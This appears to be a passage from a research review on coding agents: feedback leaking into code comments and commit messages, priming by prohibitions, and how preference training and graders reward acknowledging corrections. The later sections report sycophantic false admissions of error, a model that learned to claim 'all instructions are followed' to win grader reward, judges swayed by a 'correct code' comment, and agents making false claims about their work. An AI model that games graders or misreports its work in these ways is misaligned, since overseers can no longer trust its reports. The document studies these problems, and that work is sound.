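In Goel and colleagues' data, the nearest large comparison, 29% of the code that agents wrote while revising a fix was unneeded, compared with 25% of the code from the first attempt. Revisions were rare, and agents mostly made them in response to their own findings, not a user's objection. Revising therefore seems to add little unneeded code by itself. If users see a much larger increase after they complain, the cause is more likely to be something about the complaint, such as its wording or the user's authority.

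## How feedback gets into comments and commit messages

An agent that correctly removes only the retry loop in load_prices() still has to describe the change, and the user's remark can end up in that description. In the invented examples below, the user has written "Don't retry here, let the error through", and the new code does this.

### Forms of leakage

Some leaked comments are replies to the user that the agent has put in the file:

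```python
def load_prices(url):
    # You're right, retrying was a mistake. Errors now reach the caller.
    return fetch(url)
```

In the chat this would be an ordinary answer. In the file, nobody else can tell who "you" is or what the mistake was.

Other comments describe code that is no longer there:

```python
def load_prices(url):
    # Removed the retry loop and the one-second wait
    return fetch(url)
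```

Most functions have no retry loop, and programmers don't normally write comments to point that out. Such a comment would only inform someone who saw the earlier version.

The complaint can also shape names and tests:

```python
def load_prices_no_retry(url):
    return fetch(url)

def test_retry_loop_was_removed():
    ...
```

The new function name suggests that a retrying version exists somewhere, and every program that calls the function now has to use that name. The test may be worth keeping because the user did state a requirement, but it could be renamed test_load_prices_raises_first_network_error() so that it doesn't refer to the old loop.

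Commit messages can retell the conversation at greater length:

```
Remove retry logic per feedback

The first version retried three times. The user didn't want that,
so load_prices() now raises the error.
```

This message can be false as well as unhelpful. If the agent wrote the loop and removed it before the first commit, the loop was never in the project's history. A reviewer would see a new two-line function with a commit message about removing a loop.

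In all these cases the agent has written for the person in the conversation, but the reader is someone who never saw that conversation. The reader may be another agent, since a new session usually starts without the old chat. An agent that finds "No retries, as requested" in load_prices() can't tell whether the request applied only to that function. It might take the comment as a project rule and remove the retry loop from load_rates(), so a leaked comment could spread an overcorrection to later sessions. No one seems to have tested this.

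### What coding products tell their models

Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, in June 2025 and published its system prompt with the code. In *Gemini CLI*, Willison (2025) quotes the prompt's instruction on comments, which ends "NEVER talk to the user or describe your changes through comments." This instruction covers both kinds of comment shown above. *Claude 4 Sonnet*, a third-party copy of the prompt for another agent, Amp, also forbids comments that explain code changes, because "Explanation belongs in your text response to the user".

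Claude Code has had similar rules. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), a copy captured on 9 December 2025, tells the model never to use code comments to communicate with the user. It also warns against adding "// removed" comments where code used to be.

The instruction that best matches leakage is harder to trace. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code, and it confirmed to Fortune (2026) that "some internal source code" had leaked in a Claude Code release. *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)*, from CodeDocs Vault's anonymous notes on Claude Code's source, gives the wording as "Don't reference the current task, fix, or callers" (callers are the parts of a program that use a function). The instruction lists "added for the Y flow" as an example of what to avoid, on the grounds that such details belong in the pull request description and "rot as the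 codebase evolves".

CodeDocs Vault marks this line as an addition for Anthropic staff. A second copy, claude-code-sourcemap-site.pages.dev's *Doing Tasks*, has the same wording and restriction. The two copies may share an origin, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) is better evidence that the instruction was in the product itself, because Piebald extracts the prompts from each release with a script. Its list for version 2.1.186, released on 22 June 2026, includes a 76-token instruction against comments that explain what code does or refer to "transient task context". Claude Code has more than 500 such pieces of text and adds many of them only under certain conditions, so the list doesn't show which users' sessions included this one.

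According to Anthropic's July 2026 article on context engineering, Claude Code's prompt used to tell the model to write no comments by default and to keep any comment it did write to one short line. Anthropic knew this rule was wrong for some users and for very complex code, but without it, older models' comments would often have been incorrect. The prompt for newer models tells them to write code that resembles the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

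The new rule governs how many comments the model writes more than what they contain. If every function in a file has a comment, adding "No retries, as requested" to a new function matches the file's comment density. Anthropic thinks newer models have the judgement to handle such decisions, but the article includes no figures for comments.

These instructions show that developers saw, or at least expected, a problem, but not how common it was. CodeDocs Vault quotes a developer's note in the Claude Code source, next to an instruction on honest reporting, that puts the rate of false claims at 29–30% for one model version and 16.7% for an earlier one. It quotes no such figure for the rules on comments.

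Counting the products that have such a rule wouldn't help much either, because developers copy prompts. For example, the source code of Dart, Google's programming language, includes an agent prompt with the Gemini CLI sentence almost word for word. The rules also aren't specific to corrections, since an agent could leak a user's first request just as easily as a later objection.

### What developers report and what studies count

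DoltHub's *Comments Kill the Vibe* describes the most drastic remedy. In May 2026, a founder of the database company had Codex delete every comment from DoltLite, a variant of SQLite that adds version control, and then restore the essential ones. Codex removed 9,359 comment lines and put back 193, or about 2%. The founder argues that comments take up space in an agent's context and mislead the agent once the code has changed. For example, an agent might read in a comment that a function checks its input, long after someone removed the check.

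The 2% doesn't measure how many comments were useful, because Codex at first restored comments in only four files and reached 193 lines only after more prompting. The founder reports that the agents worked better afterwards but gives no measurements. The purge covered all comments, and the article doesn't say how many contained anything from a conversation.

The article's example of a needless comment shows how hard it is to tell needless comments from useful ones. The comment explains how a function finds a common ancestor of two versions of a database, and adds that the simple method is good enough because Dolt accepts any common ancestor. An agent could work out the method from the code, as the founder says, but it might not work out why the simple method is acceptable.

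In July 2026, the software engineer Kenton Varda declared a moratorium on AI-written change descriptions in his team (quoted in Willison, 2026). He found them "worse than useless" for reviewing because they listed details anyone could see in the code and left out the broader explanation needed to understand it. His criticism is relevant to Claude Code's rule for staff, under which task details go in the pull request description, although he wasn't complaining about leakage. Moving details there helps only if the description also explains what the change is for.

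Researchers have measured many properties of agents' code comments and commit messages, but apparently not how often conversation leaks into them. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) sorted about 19,000 review comments on agents' pull requests by theme. Documentation accounted for 11.4% and style for 10.3%. Complaints about leaked conversation could be in either group, since the main themes reported don't separate them.

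Other studies count comments but don't analyze their content. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found a higher proportion of comments in AI-generated files than in human-written ones. Agents differ widely, however. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), the median comment ratio in added code was 0.076 for Claude Code, 0.065 for GitHub Copilot, 0.042 for Cursor, and zero for Codex, Devin (another agent) and human developers. At least half of Codex's changes therefore added no comments that feedback could have leaked into, though it could still have leaked into their commit messages.

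The usual measures of message quality could miss feedback that leaks into the text. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, using a sample from each group to assess the text. Agents' commit messages matched the changed code slightly better than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. Their pull request descriptions matched the commit messages slightly worse, at 0.86 against 0.88. A message such as "Remove retry logic per feedback" would match a commit that deletes a retry loop quite well, and repeating "per feedback" in the description would make the description match the commit message more closely.

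In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) searched the same agents' pull request descriptions for 15 polite expressions, including "sorry" and "let me know". Cursor used them unusually often. This search comes closer to detecting text addressed to a person, but pull request descriptions are supposed to address a reviewer, so polite expressions there aren't necessarily leakage.

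Part of the problem may fit best under an existing category, the phantom change, where a description claims a change that the code does not contain. A message about removing a loop that was never committed would qualify. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches of all kinds in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, and these took 3.5 times as long to merge. That figure can't be used as a rate of leakage because it includes descriptions that are only incomplete and leaves out leaked text that is accurate.

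Public pull requests also don't include the private chat that came before them. Researchers could search for phrases such as "as requested", but people write those phrases too, and a remark leaked from the chat may not contain one.

### Why an agent might write to the wrong reader

The simplest explanation is that the model confuses its audiences. It produces both chat replies and file contents as text, but writes the files inside a tool call. nilenso conjectures that Google's rule was a response to a model that treated the codebase as a second chat window. The December 2025 Claude Code prompt offers some support for this, because it also forbids using the terminal's echo command, which prints text, to pass thoughts or explanations to the user. If the model was doing that, the problem wasn't limited to comments.

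The model may also be using comments to reason. It writes from top to bottom, so a comment can influence the code below it. "No retries, errors are passed through as requested" comes just before the return statement in load_prices(), and writing it may have helped the model leave the loop out. nilenso also raises this possibility, and wonders whether Gemini CLI's developers mistook the model's reasoning for messages to the user.

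*Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) measured how much of models' code output consists of comments, both by default and in a condition with no comments wanted:

| Model | By default | No comments wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.7% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0.6% | 0.1% |

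Some models write enough comments that they could be doing a good deal of reasoning in them, while others write almost none, though the figures don't show which comments are reasoning. A rule against comments can work almost completely in one model and poorly in another, so including the rule in a prompt doesn't mean the behaviour has stopped.

Reasoning about the code is a weak explanation for why agents repeat feedback in commit messages, because they usually write these messages after the code is finished. It also doesn't explain the words "as requested", which add nothing to a plan for the code.

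Imitation explains those words better. nilenso points to tutorials, in which a teacher talks to the reader through comments. Code review is another likely source. A programmer may answer a reviewer with "Removed, as requested", or commit a change as "Address review comments". The review tool keeps that discussion next to the code, so colleagues can look it up, but when an agent uses such phrases after a private chat, readers can't find the discussion.

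The harness may also contribute. According to CodeDocs Vault, when Claude Code summarises a long session, it is instructed to include every user message and pay special attention to feedback, particularly where the user wanted something done differently. This is a sensible way to avoid forgetting corrections, but if the agent then writes a commit message, the complaint is one of the most prominent things left in its context.

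These explanations are compatible, and each fits some cases better than others. "You're right" in a comment looks like the model confusing its audience, while "per feedback" in a commit message looks more like imitation. Telling the model not to mention something may also prime it to do so, and training may reward the model for showing that it listened.

### When a trace is worth keeping

Removing every trace of a correction would cause a different problem. Pan's *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent* describes agents that restore code somebody deleted on purpose. An agent notices that a small helper function is missing and writes it again, or it brings back a library the team replaced months ago. It may also remove an odd-looking check that protects a single customer's data. In each case the agent can see the current code but not the reason for it. Pan gives examples but doesn't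 count how often this happens.

The corrected load_prices() is an easy target for this. It makes a network call without handling failures, while three other functions in the project retry. A later agent could reasonably conclude that somebody forgot the loop. Even "No retries, as requested" might prevent that mistake, because it shows that the omission was deliberate. But it gives the reader no way to judge whether the request still applies. A comment with the lasting reason does:

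```python
def load_prices(url):
    # The nightly job reruns failed loads. Retrying here as well
    # would multiply requests to the price server.
    return fetch(url)
```

A comment that gives the reason for a change makes sense to someone who never saw the chat, and the reader doesn't need to know who asked for the change. If the agent removed a loop because of a nightly job and the team later drops that job, a developer can see that the reason no longer applies and put the loop back.

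This comment would still break Claude Code's rule for staff because it mentions a caller. The rule is reasonable, since someone could change the nightly job without opening this file. A safer comment would state what callers can rely on: "Raises NetworkError on the first failure; callers decide whether to retry." That stays true whichever program calls load_prices(). The detail about the nightly job can go in the commit message, which doesn't need to stay current because it describes the project at one moment.

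Under the same staff rules, the model may remove an existing comment only if it is also removing the code the comment describes or knows the comment is wrong, because a comment that seems pointless may record "a lesson from a past bug". DoltHub's purge risked deleting such comments. Both approaches are reasonable if most comments are worthless and a few are very valuable, so the choice depends on how well an agent can tell which are which.

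In the running example, the user gave no reason. The agent may find one by looking at the nightly job, or it can ask. If it finds nothing, it should leave the comment out and describe the change plainly in the commit message. It shouldn't make up a plausible reason, because later readers would have no cause to doubt it.

Users sometimes give the reason for a correction. In an example from *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026), an engineer tells an agent not to retry at fixed intervals, because all the waiting requests then hit the receiving system at once when it recovers. The agent switches to growing, randomised delays. A comment saying "Use random delays as requested" would be leakage, but one explaining the problem with simultaneous retries would help anyone tempted to simplify the code.

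The paper proposes keeping the conversation in a record linked to the commit, with passwords and other secrets removed, so that people can look up the reason for a change without the code having to mention the conversation. When someone later asks whether these retries should use a fixed delay, the system finds the engineer's remark and reads only the five turns around it, about 1,500 tokens.

*Lore* (2026) proposes to store such reasons in commit messages, in labelled lines that agents can search. For load_prices(), a message might look like this:

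```
Let load_prices() raise network errors

The nightly job already reruns failed loads.

Rejected: keep the loop with a shorter delay
```

The "Rejected" line also comes from the conversation, but it records an alternative the next agent should not try again. Before changing a file, an agent runs a command that loads the decisions recorded for that file. Another command lists constraints that may be out of date.

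Pan objects to relying on the commit history because agents rarely look at it unless told to. Lore depends on agents noticing its files or commits and then running the command. A comment next to the code needs no such step, which is an argument for putting the most important reasons there. But when someone deletes a whole file, no code is left to comment on, so the reason has to go somewhere else.

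Corrections about how the agent should work in general don't belong in load_prices() or its commit message. Claude Code has a separate memory for them. The model's instructions, as reproduced by CodeDocs Vault, are to record each rule with the user's reason and the situations it applies to, and to save approaches the user has approved. They include a warning that an agent that saves only corrections may "grow overly cautious".

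## Why forbidding something can make a model name it

Many corrections and standing instructions tell an agent what not to do. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts that developers had written into software, found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of them. A prohibition has to name what it forbids, so "Don't retry here" puts the word "retry" into the context, possibly for the first time. The loop the agent wrote in load_prices() contains "attempt", "raise" and "sleep", but not "retry".

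### Priming and suppression

Mentioning a word makes a language model more likely to produce it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Llama See, Llama Do* with GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. For example, putting "Japan is in Asia" before the unfinished statement "Greece is located on the continent of" raised the probability of "Asia". Even a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about mangoes, became more likely after it was mentioned. Such words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the mention could multiply it by 10 to 100.

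Forbidding something can prime a model to name it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same priming effect for whole sentences in 26 open models, and the effect was weaker in larger models.

The "don't" in a prohibition works against priming by suppressing the word. Suppose a word has odds of 1 to 1,000 of coming next, and mentioning it multiplies the odds by 50. If the "don't" divides them by 500, the word ends up a tenth as likely as before. If it divides them only by 10, the word ends up five times as likely as if nobody had brought it up, although the prohibition did have an effect. (These numbers are invented.)

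When a model would have used a word anyway, forbidding it usually makes the model less likely to use it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes something without using certain obvious words. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, 34.0% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules. Listing them raised that to 91.2%. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning off, the figure rose from 24.7% to 72.2%, and with reasoning on, it reached 97.4%. When the researchers instead left the words out of Gemma's prompt and steered its internal activity away from them, 55.7% of its descriptions complied, so naming the words worked better than steering.

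### The Pink Elephant problem

Older models sometimes got no benefit from a prohibition. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, gave the problem its name. In their example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities must not bring up American ones. Their test conversations led towards a forbidden topic, and the system prompt either didn't mention the topic or told the model to avoid it and discuss a named alternative. These are the shares of replies that mentioned the topic:

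| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |

The untrained 7B model mentioned the topic three percentage points more often when told to avoid it, which is more than twice the stated error of 1.3 points. The instruction made no difference for the untrained 13B model.

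The remedy was a training method called Direct Principle Feedback. A language model wrote conversations in which the chatbot's last reply mentioned a forbidden topic, then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the topic. The researchers trained the OpenHermes models to prefer the rewritten reply to the original. The test used pairs of topics that were not in the training data, so the improvement showed that the models had learned to avoid whatever topic the prompt forbade. When the prompt did not forbid a topic, they mentioned it as often as before the training.

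A model can obey a ban and still name what was banned. The paper's example of good behaviour is a chatbot that apologises for being unable to answer questions about American universities. That reply follows the rule, but it would probably have failed the test, in which GPT-4 checked for any direct or indirect mention of the topic. The comment "no retries" in load_prices() is a similar case.

### What happens as more text follows

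Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied what happens when other text comes between a prohibition and the model's answer. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear struggled not to. The researchers call the corresponding effect in models ironic rebound. They built 5,000 prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." and added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text was on topic ("Cows and pigs are often raised for food"), grammatical filler with little content, or a restatement of the surrounding text without the forbidden word.

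They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b, and calculated

rebound = log₂ p(word) − average log₂ p(word) after the longest distractors

where p is the probability that the forbidden word comes next. Each unit, or bit, means a doubling. Rebound was generally strongest with text on the topic and weakest with restatements. In Llama 3 8B it peaked at 13.2 bits with text on the topic, a factor of more than 9,000, and at 5.9 bits with restatements, a factor of about 60. Qwen3-14B showed no such advantage for restatements, and gpt-oss-20b showed little or no rebound of any kind.

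Mann and colleagues write that longer distractors intensify the rebound, but their detailed results show that in eight of the nine models it had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors.

The formula also makes it hard to attribute the effect to the prohibition, because it compares a recent ban with an old one instead of comparing the same prompt with and without the ban. Any recently mentioned word might lose probability as more text follows, whether or not the user forbade it. A passage about cows and pigs also makes "sheep" a natural next word, even without a ban. The researchers defined a score based on prompts without the ban, but their main results don't use it.

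To find the source of the rebound, they disabled attention heads in Llama 3 8B one at a time and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability. Heads in the first eight of its 32 layers mostly suppressed the word. The middle layers contained both the strongest suppressors, around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers, around layers 12 to 17. Of the more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Niu and colleagues had also traced priming to 3% to 10% of heads, but no one seems to have checked whether the heads behind priming are the same as those behind the rebound.

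### How strongly the model wanted the word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compares how likely a model is to use a word with and without a ban on it. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and added a ban to one version of each, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer". The word's probability without the ban, P₀, measures the pull towards it, which Rana calls semantic pressure. Suppression is P₀ − P₁, where P₁ is the word's probability with the ban.

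The stronger the pull, the more often the model broke the rule. It used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when P₀ was at least 0.8. Rana fitted the curve

chance of a violation = 1/(1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P₀)),

which gives about 6% for a P₀ of 0.1 and 39% for a P₀ of 0.9. Individual prompts varied widely around it.

Rana then compared prompts where the model's most likely answer avoided the word with prompts where it didn't:

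| Pull towards the word | Suppression when the model complied | Suppression when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ of 0.8 or more | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| P₀ below 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.41 |

The negative value means that the ban raised the word's probability by 41 percentage points. Part of the contrast follows from the definitions, since a model is unlikely to fail unless P₁ is high. But it is good evidence of priming when a word was unlikely before the ban and likely after it. These cases were rare, as the model failed on only 62 of the 1,004 prompts with a weak pull.

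Across all prompts, the ban raised the word's probability in 27.2% of the 624 failures and 12.8% of the 1,876 successes. The model still avoided the word in more than half of the roughly 410 prompts (16%) where the ban raised its probability. In another 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably but not enough to prevent the word. Priming therefore explains a minority of failures, and weak suppression is more common.

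The failures and successes diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information, pushed the output towards the forbidden word. They pushed harder in the failures, while attention counteracted them less. The model attended more to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this can't be the cause. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Rana had not checked whether such signs also appeared in the successes. Rana reran all the experiments for the revised version, which corrects this and several other errors.

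Mann and colleagues found the decisive heads in the middle layers, while Rana found the divergence near the end. They used different models and measures, so it is still unclear where models generally resolve the conflict.

### "No retries" as a side effect

In load_prices(), the agent is strongly inclined to write a retry loop because it has just written one. If the ban fails there, suppression was probably too weak. This is consistent with *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026), which found that models met more than 99% of requirements that matched normal practice, but that compliance was about nine percentage points lower for requirements that went against their defaults. Most of the failures in the second group concerned web page styling.

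The pull towards the word "retry" in a comment is much weaker, because without the correction an agent would have little reason to mention retries above "return fetch(url)". This case resembles Rana's prompts with a low P₀, where the word sometimes appeared because the ban mentioned it.

The experiments forbade a word or a topic, whereas "Don't retry here" forbids an action and leaves the agent free to write about it. The instruction should therefore suppress the retry loop, but it may also prime the agent to mention retries in any text it writes afterwards. The agent could then leave the loop out of the code and still put "no retries" in the comment.

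This is a hypothesis, because none of these experiments looked at code comments. The agent may have added the comment for another reason, such as imitating replies to code reviewers. The comment in the example, "No retries, errors are passed through as requested", repeats both halves of the user's remark, including "let the error through", which forbids nothing. Priming by any mention could explain this, but so could a habit of restating the request.

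If the hypothesis is right, the effect is probably weaker in the models people now use for coding. Priming was weaker in the larger of Liu and Chu's models, and reasoning made gpt-oss-20b much better at avoiding forbidden words. But none of the three papers on prohibitions tested current coding models, and a model that is better at following rules won't necessarily leave out a comment about retries, because the comment breaks no rule.

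### Saying what to do instead

The usual advice is to replace a prohibition with a positive instruction. Anthropic's prompting guide recommends asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of forbidding markdown. The guide gives no measurements to support this, and its sample prompts still contain "DO NOT" and "NEVER". Anthropic also replaced Claude Code's rule against comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code, but it attributed the change to newer models' better judgement, not to priming.

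The closest test is in Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They expressed the same requirement in several ways and had a program check the answers of up to 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These are the results for answers of an exact length, averaged over eleven models:

| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
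| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |

Models complied more often with the positive wording than with two of the negative ones, but the last row shows that negation alone isn't the problem. In a follow-up with nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end lowered compliance by 18.2 percentage points, almost as much as the "avoid" wording. When the instruction was to answer in a strict data format, compliance was poor with every wording but highest with "avoid".

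Another of their tests required the models to use a given keyword exactly once. Six models did so in 77.4% of answers with the positive wording and 44.3% with the "avoid" wording. Most failures came from leaving the word out, whereas priming would suggest that they came from repeating it. In a set of seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9% with the "avoid" wording. The negative wording seems to have suppressed a word that the models were supposed to use, which looks more like overcorrection than priming. Claude Haiku 4.5 was hardly affected.

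Zhan and colleagues didn't compare forbidding an action with requesting its alternative, which is the choice a user faces in load_prices(). Rana, like Mann and colleagues, suggests positive wording as a remedy, but neither tested it. The Pink Elephant prompts named an alternative alongside the ban, but the untrained OpenHermes models still brought up the forbidden topic at least as often as they did without the instruction.

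A positive correction must also rule out the unwanted code. "Let the error reach the caller" avoids the word "retry", but the original loop already does this after the third failure, so an agent could reasonably leave the loop alone. "Call fetch(url) once and let any error reach the caller" requires the same change as the ban without mentioning retries.

The model could also copy this wording into a comment, since any words in the context can prime it. But a comment such as "Any error reaches the caller" would at least describe the current code.

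## What training rewards in a response to feedback

The words of a correction can prime an agent to mention retries, but training may also have taught the agent that mentioning them pays. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r that predicts these choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

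The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger β shifts more probability towards high-scoring replies.

Suppose two replies make the same edit to load_prices(), but one also praises the user for being right. If raters prefer that reply 60% of the time, its score is 0.41 higher. If 20% of the model's replies contained such a line before training, 27% will contain one after training with a β of 1, and 65% with a β of 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mild preference among raters can make such lines much more common.

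### Whether raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy research began with the suspicion that human raters reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants. When a user questioned its answers, one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. To see whether raters encouraged such behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, and used the labels to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

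Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Replies that repeated a user's mistake became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but less common when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training increases a behaviour. Let p be the share of the model's original replies that have some feature, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. Training changes that share by

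p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over replies with the feature, m₀ is the average over replies without it, and Z is the average over all replies. In the example above with a β of 5, m₁ is 7.6, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.3, which gives the rise of about 45 percentage points. If the model never produces the feature, p is zero and training of this kind can't introduce it. With a high β, a few replies with very high scores can dominate m₁, so the feature can spread even if replies that have it score worse on average.

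The formula holds for any feature, including a line that acknowledges a correction, but the researchers only measured agreement with false claims. For each question, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward models discouraged sycophancy more often than they encouraged it. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

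The newest study of rater preferences, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found an even weaker effect. It checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement before counting agreement as a fault. In three datasets, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where the user was right. There were exceptions, such as a gap of 23.4 points when users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on replies, made invalid moral claims.

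None of these studies had raters judge a coding agent's response to a correction. An agent that follows a valid correction isn't being sycophantic, so a preference for agreement could be harmless in that case. But the studies leave open whether raters who see two identical edits prefer the reply that puts more emphasis on having listened. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. If so, users' ratings of their own coding sessions would be a risky source of training data.

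### What a grader can credit

Developers also use automatic graders, which can be test suites or other language models. A language model grader often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply. Training with this kind of grader can produce displays of compliance. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using a rubric for each prompt. Early in the experiments, the model started adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, and the grader gave these replies undeserved rewards. The researchers don't report how often this happened, and the tasks were ordinary chat rather than code.

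Claims of this kind also influence graders of code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked language models to judge programs without running them. They then added the comment "correct code" at the top of each program and changed nothing else. These are the shares of 200 wrong and 200 right Python programs that three of the judges accepted:

| Judge | Wrong, no comment | Wrong, with comment | Right, no comment | Right, with comment |
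|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 64.2% | 82.8% |

The comment made the judges more likely to accept a program whether or not it worked, so a model trained with such a judge would gain from adding the comment either way. Comments suggesting that an expert had written the code had much less effect. These judges are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language in maths solutions raised the scores GPT-4o gave by up to 4.2%, and GPT-4o was the most robust judge tested.

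Adding more model judges may not solve the problem if they share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model judges' and human raters' ratings of the same outputs. The model judges' ratings tended to match what the rated model had reported about itself, but the human ratings did not.

A rubric can favour visible acknowledgement even if the grader applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from medical and scientific rubrics. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second. Judges using the rubric preferred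 the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

For load_prices(), it would be easy to write the criterion "Explains that the retry loop is gone," and a sentence in the reply would satisfy it. To check "Leaves everything else alone," the grader must compare the whole project before and after. But it is only a conjecture that graders give a stated fix more credit than a silent one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 34.6% of the 53,447 cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, it had treated something missing or unstated as if it were in the reply. Such a grader might credit a silent fix too. For code, a test can confirm that load_prices() raises the first error, regardless of what the reply explains.

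The wording of a rubric can itself encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The one for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, either with one of these rubrics or with one that favoured the opposite value. In this method, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and a reply's training signal is

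(its score − the group's average score)/the group's standard deviation.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If four replies score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75, the best one gets a signal of 1.73, the same as it would get with scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90. When every reply in a group fixes the code, a tiny bonus for announcing the fix could therefore determine which reply training reinforces.

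The effect was modest. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The models trained on the values had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the gap grew during training. However, the researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and randomly chosen values could raise or lower inappropriate agreement. Outside training, putting a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average across 14 models. So some of the agreement users see comes from the context rather than training.

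### Damage the reward doesn't count

If a reward depends only on whether the latest request was met, an agent loses no reward by damaging other code. The rubrics in He et al. cover the instructions that apply to the final turn of a conversation, including those carried over from earlier turns. In one example, a user asked for two hikes in a list to be replaced. The rubric checks that those two are gone and that the list has the right length, order and format, but it doesn't check that the other hikes were kept. A reply that replaced the whole list could therefore have earned full marks.

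Including the missing requirement in the rubric might not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common cause of undeserved credit (32.9% of cases) was a grader giving credit for a two-part criterion when only one part was met. "Removes the loop from load_prices() and keeps the other three" also has two parts.

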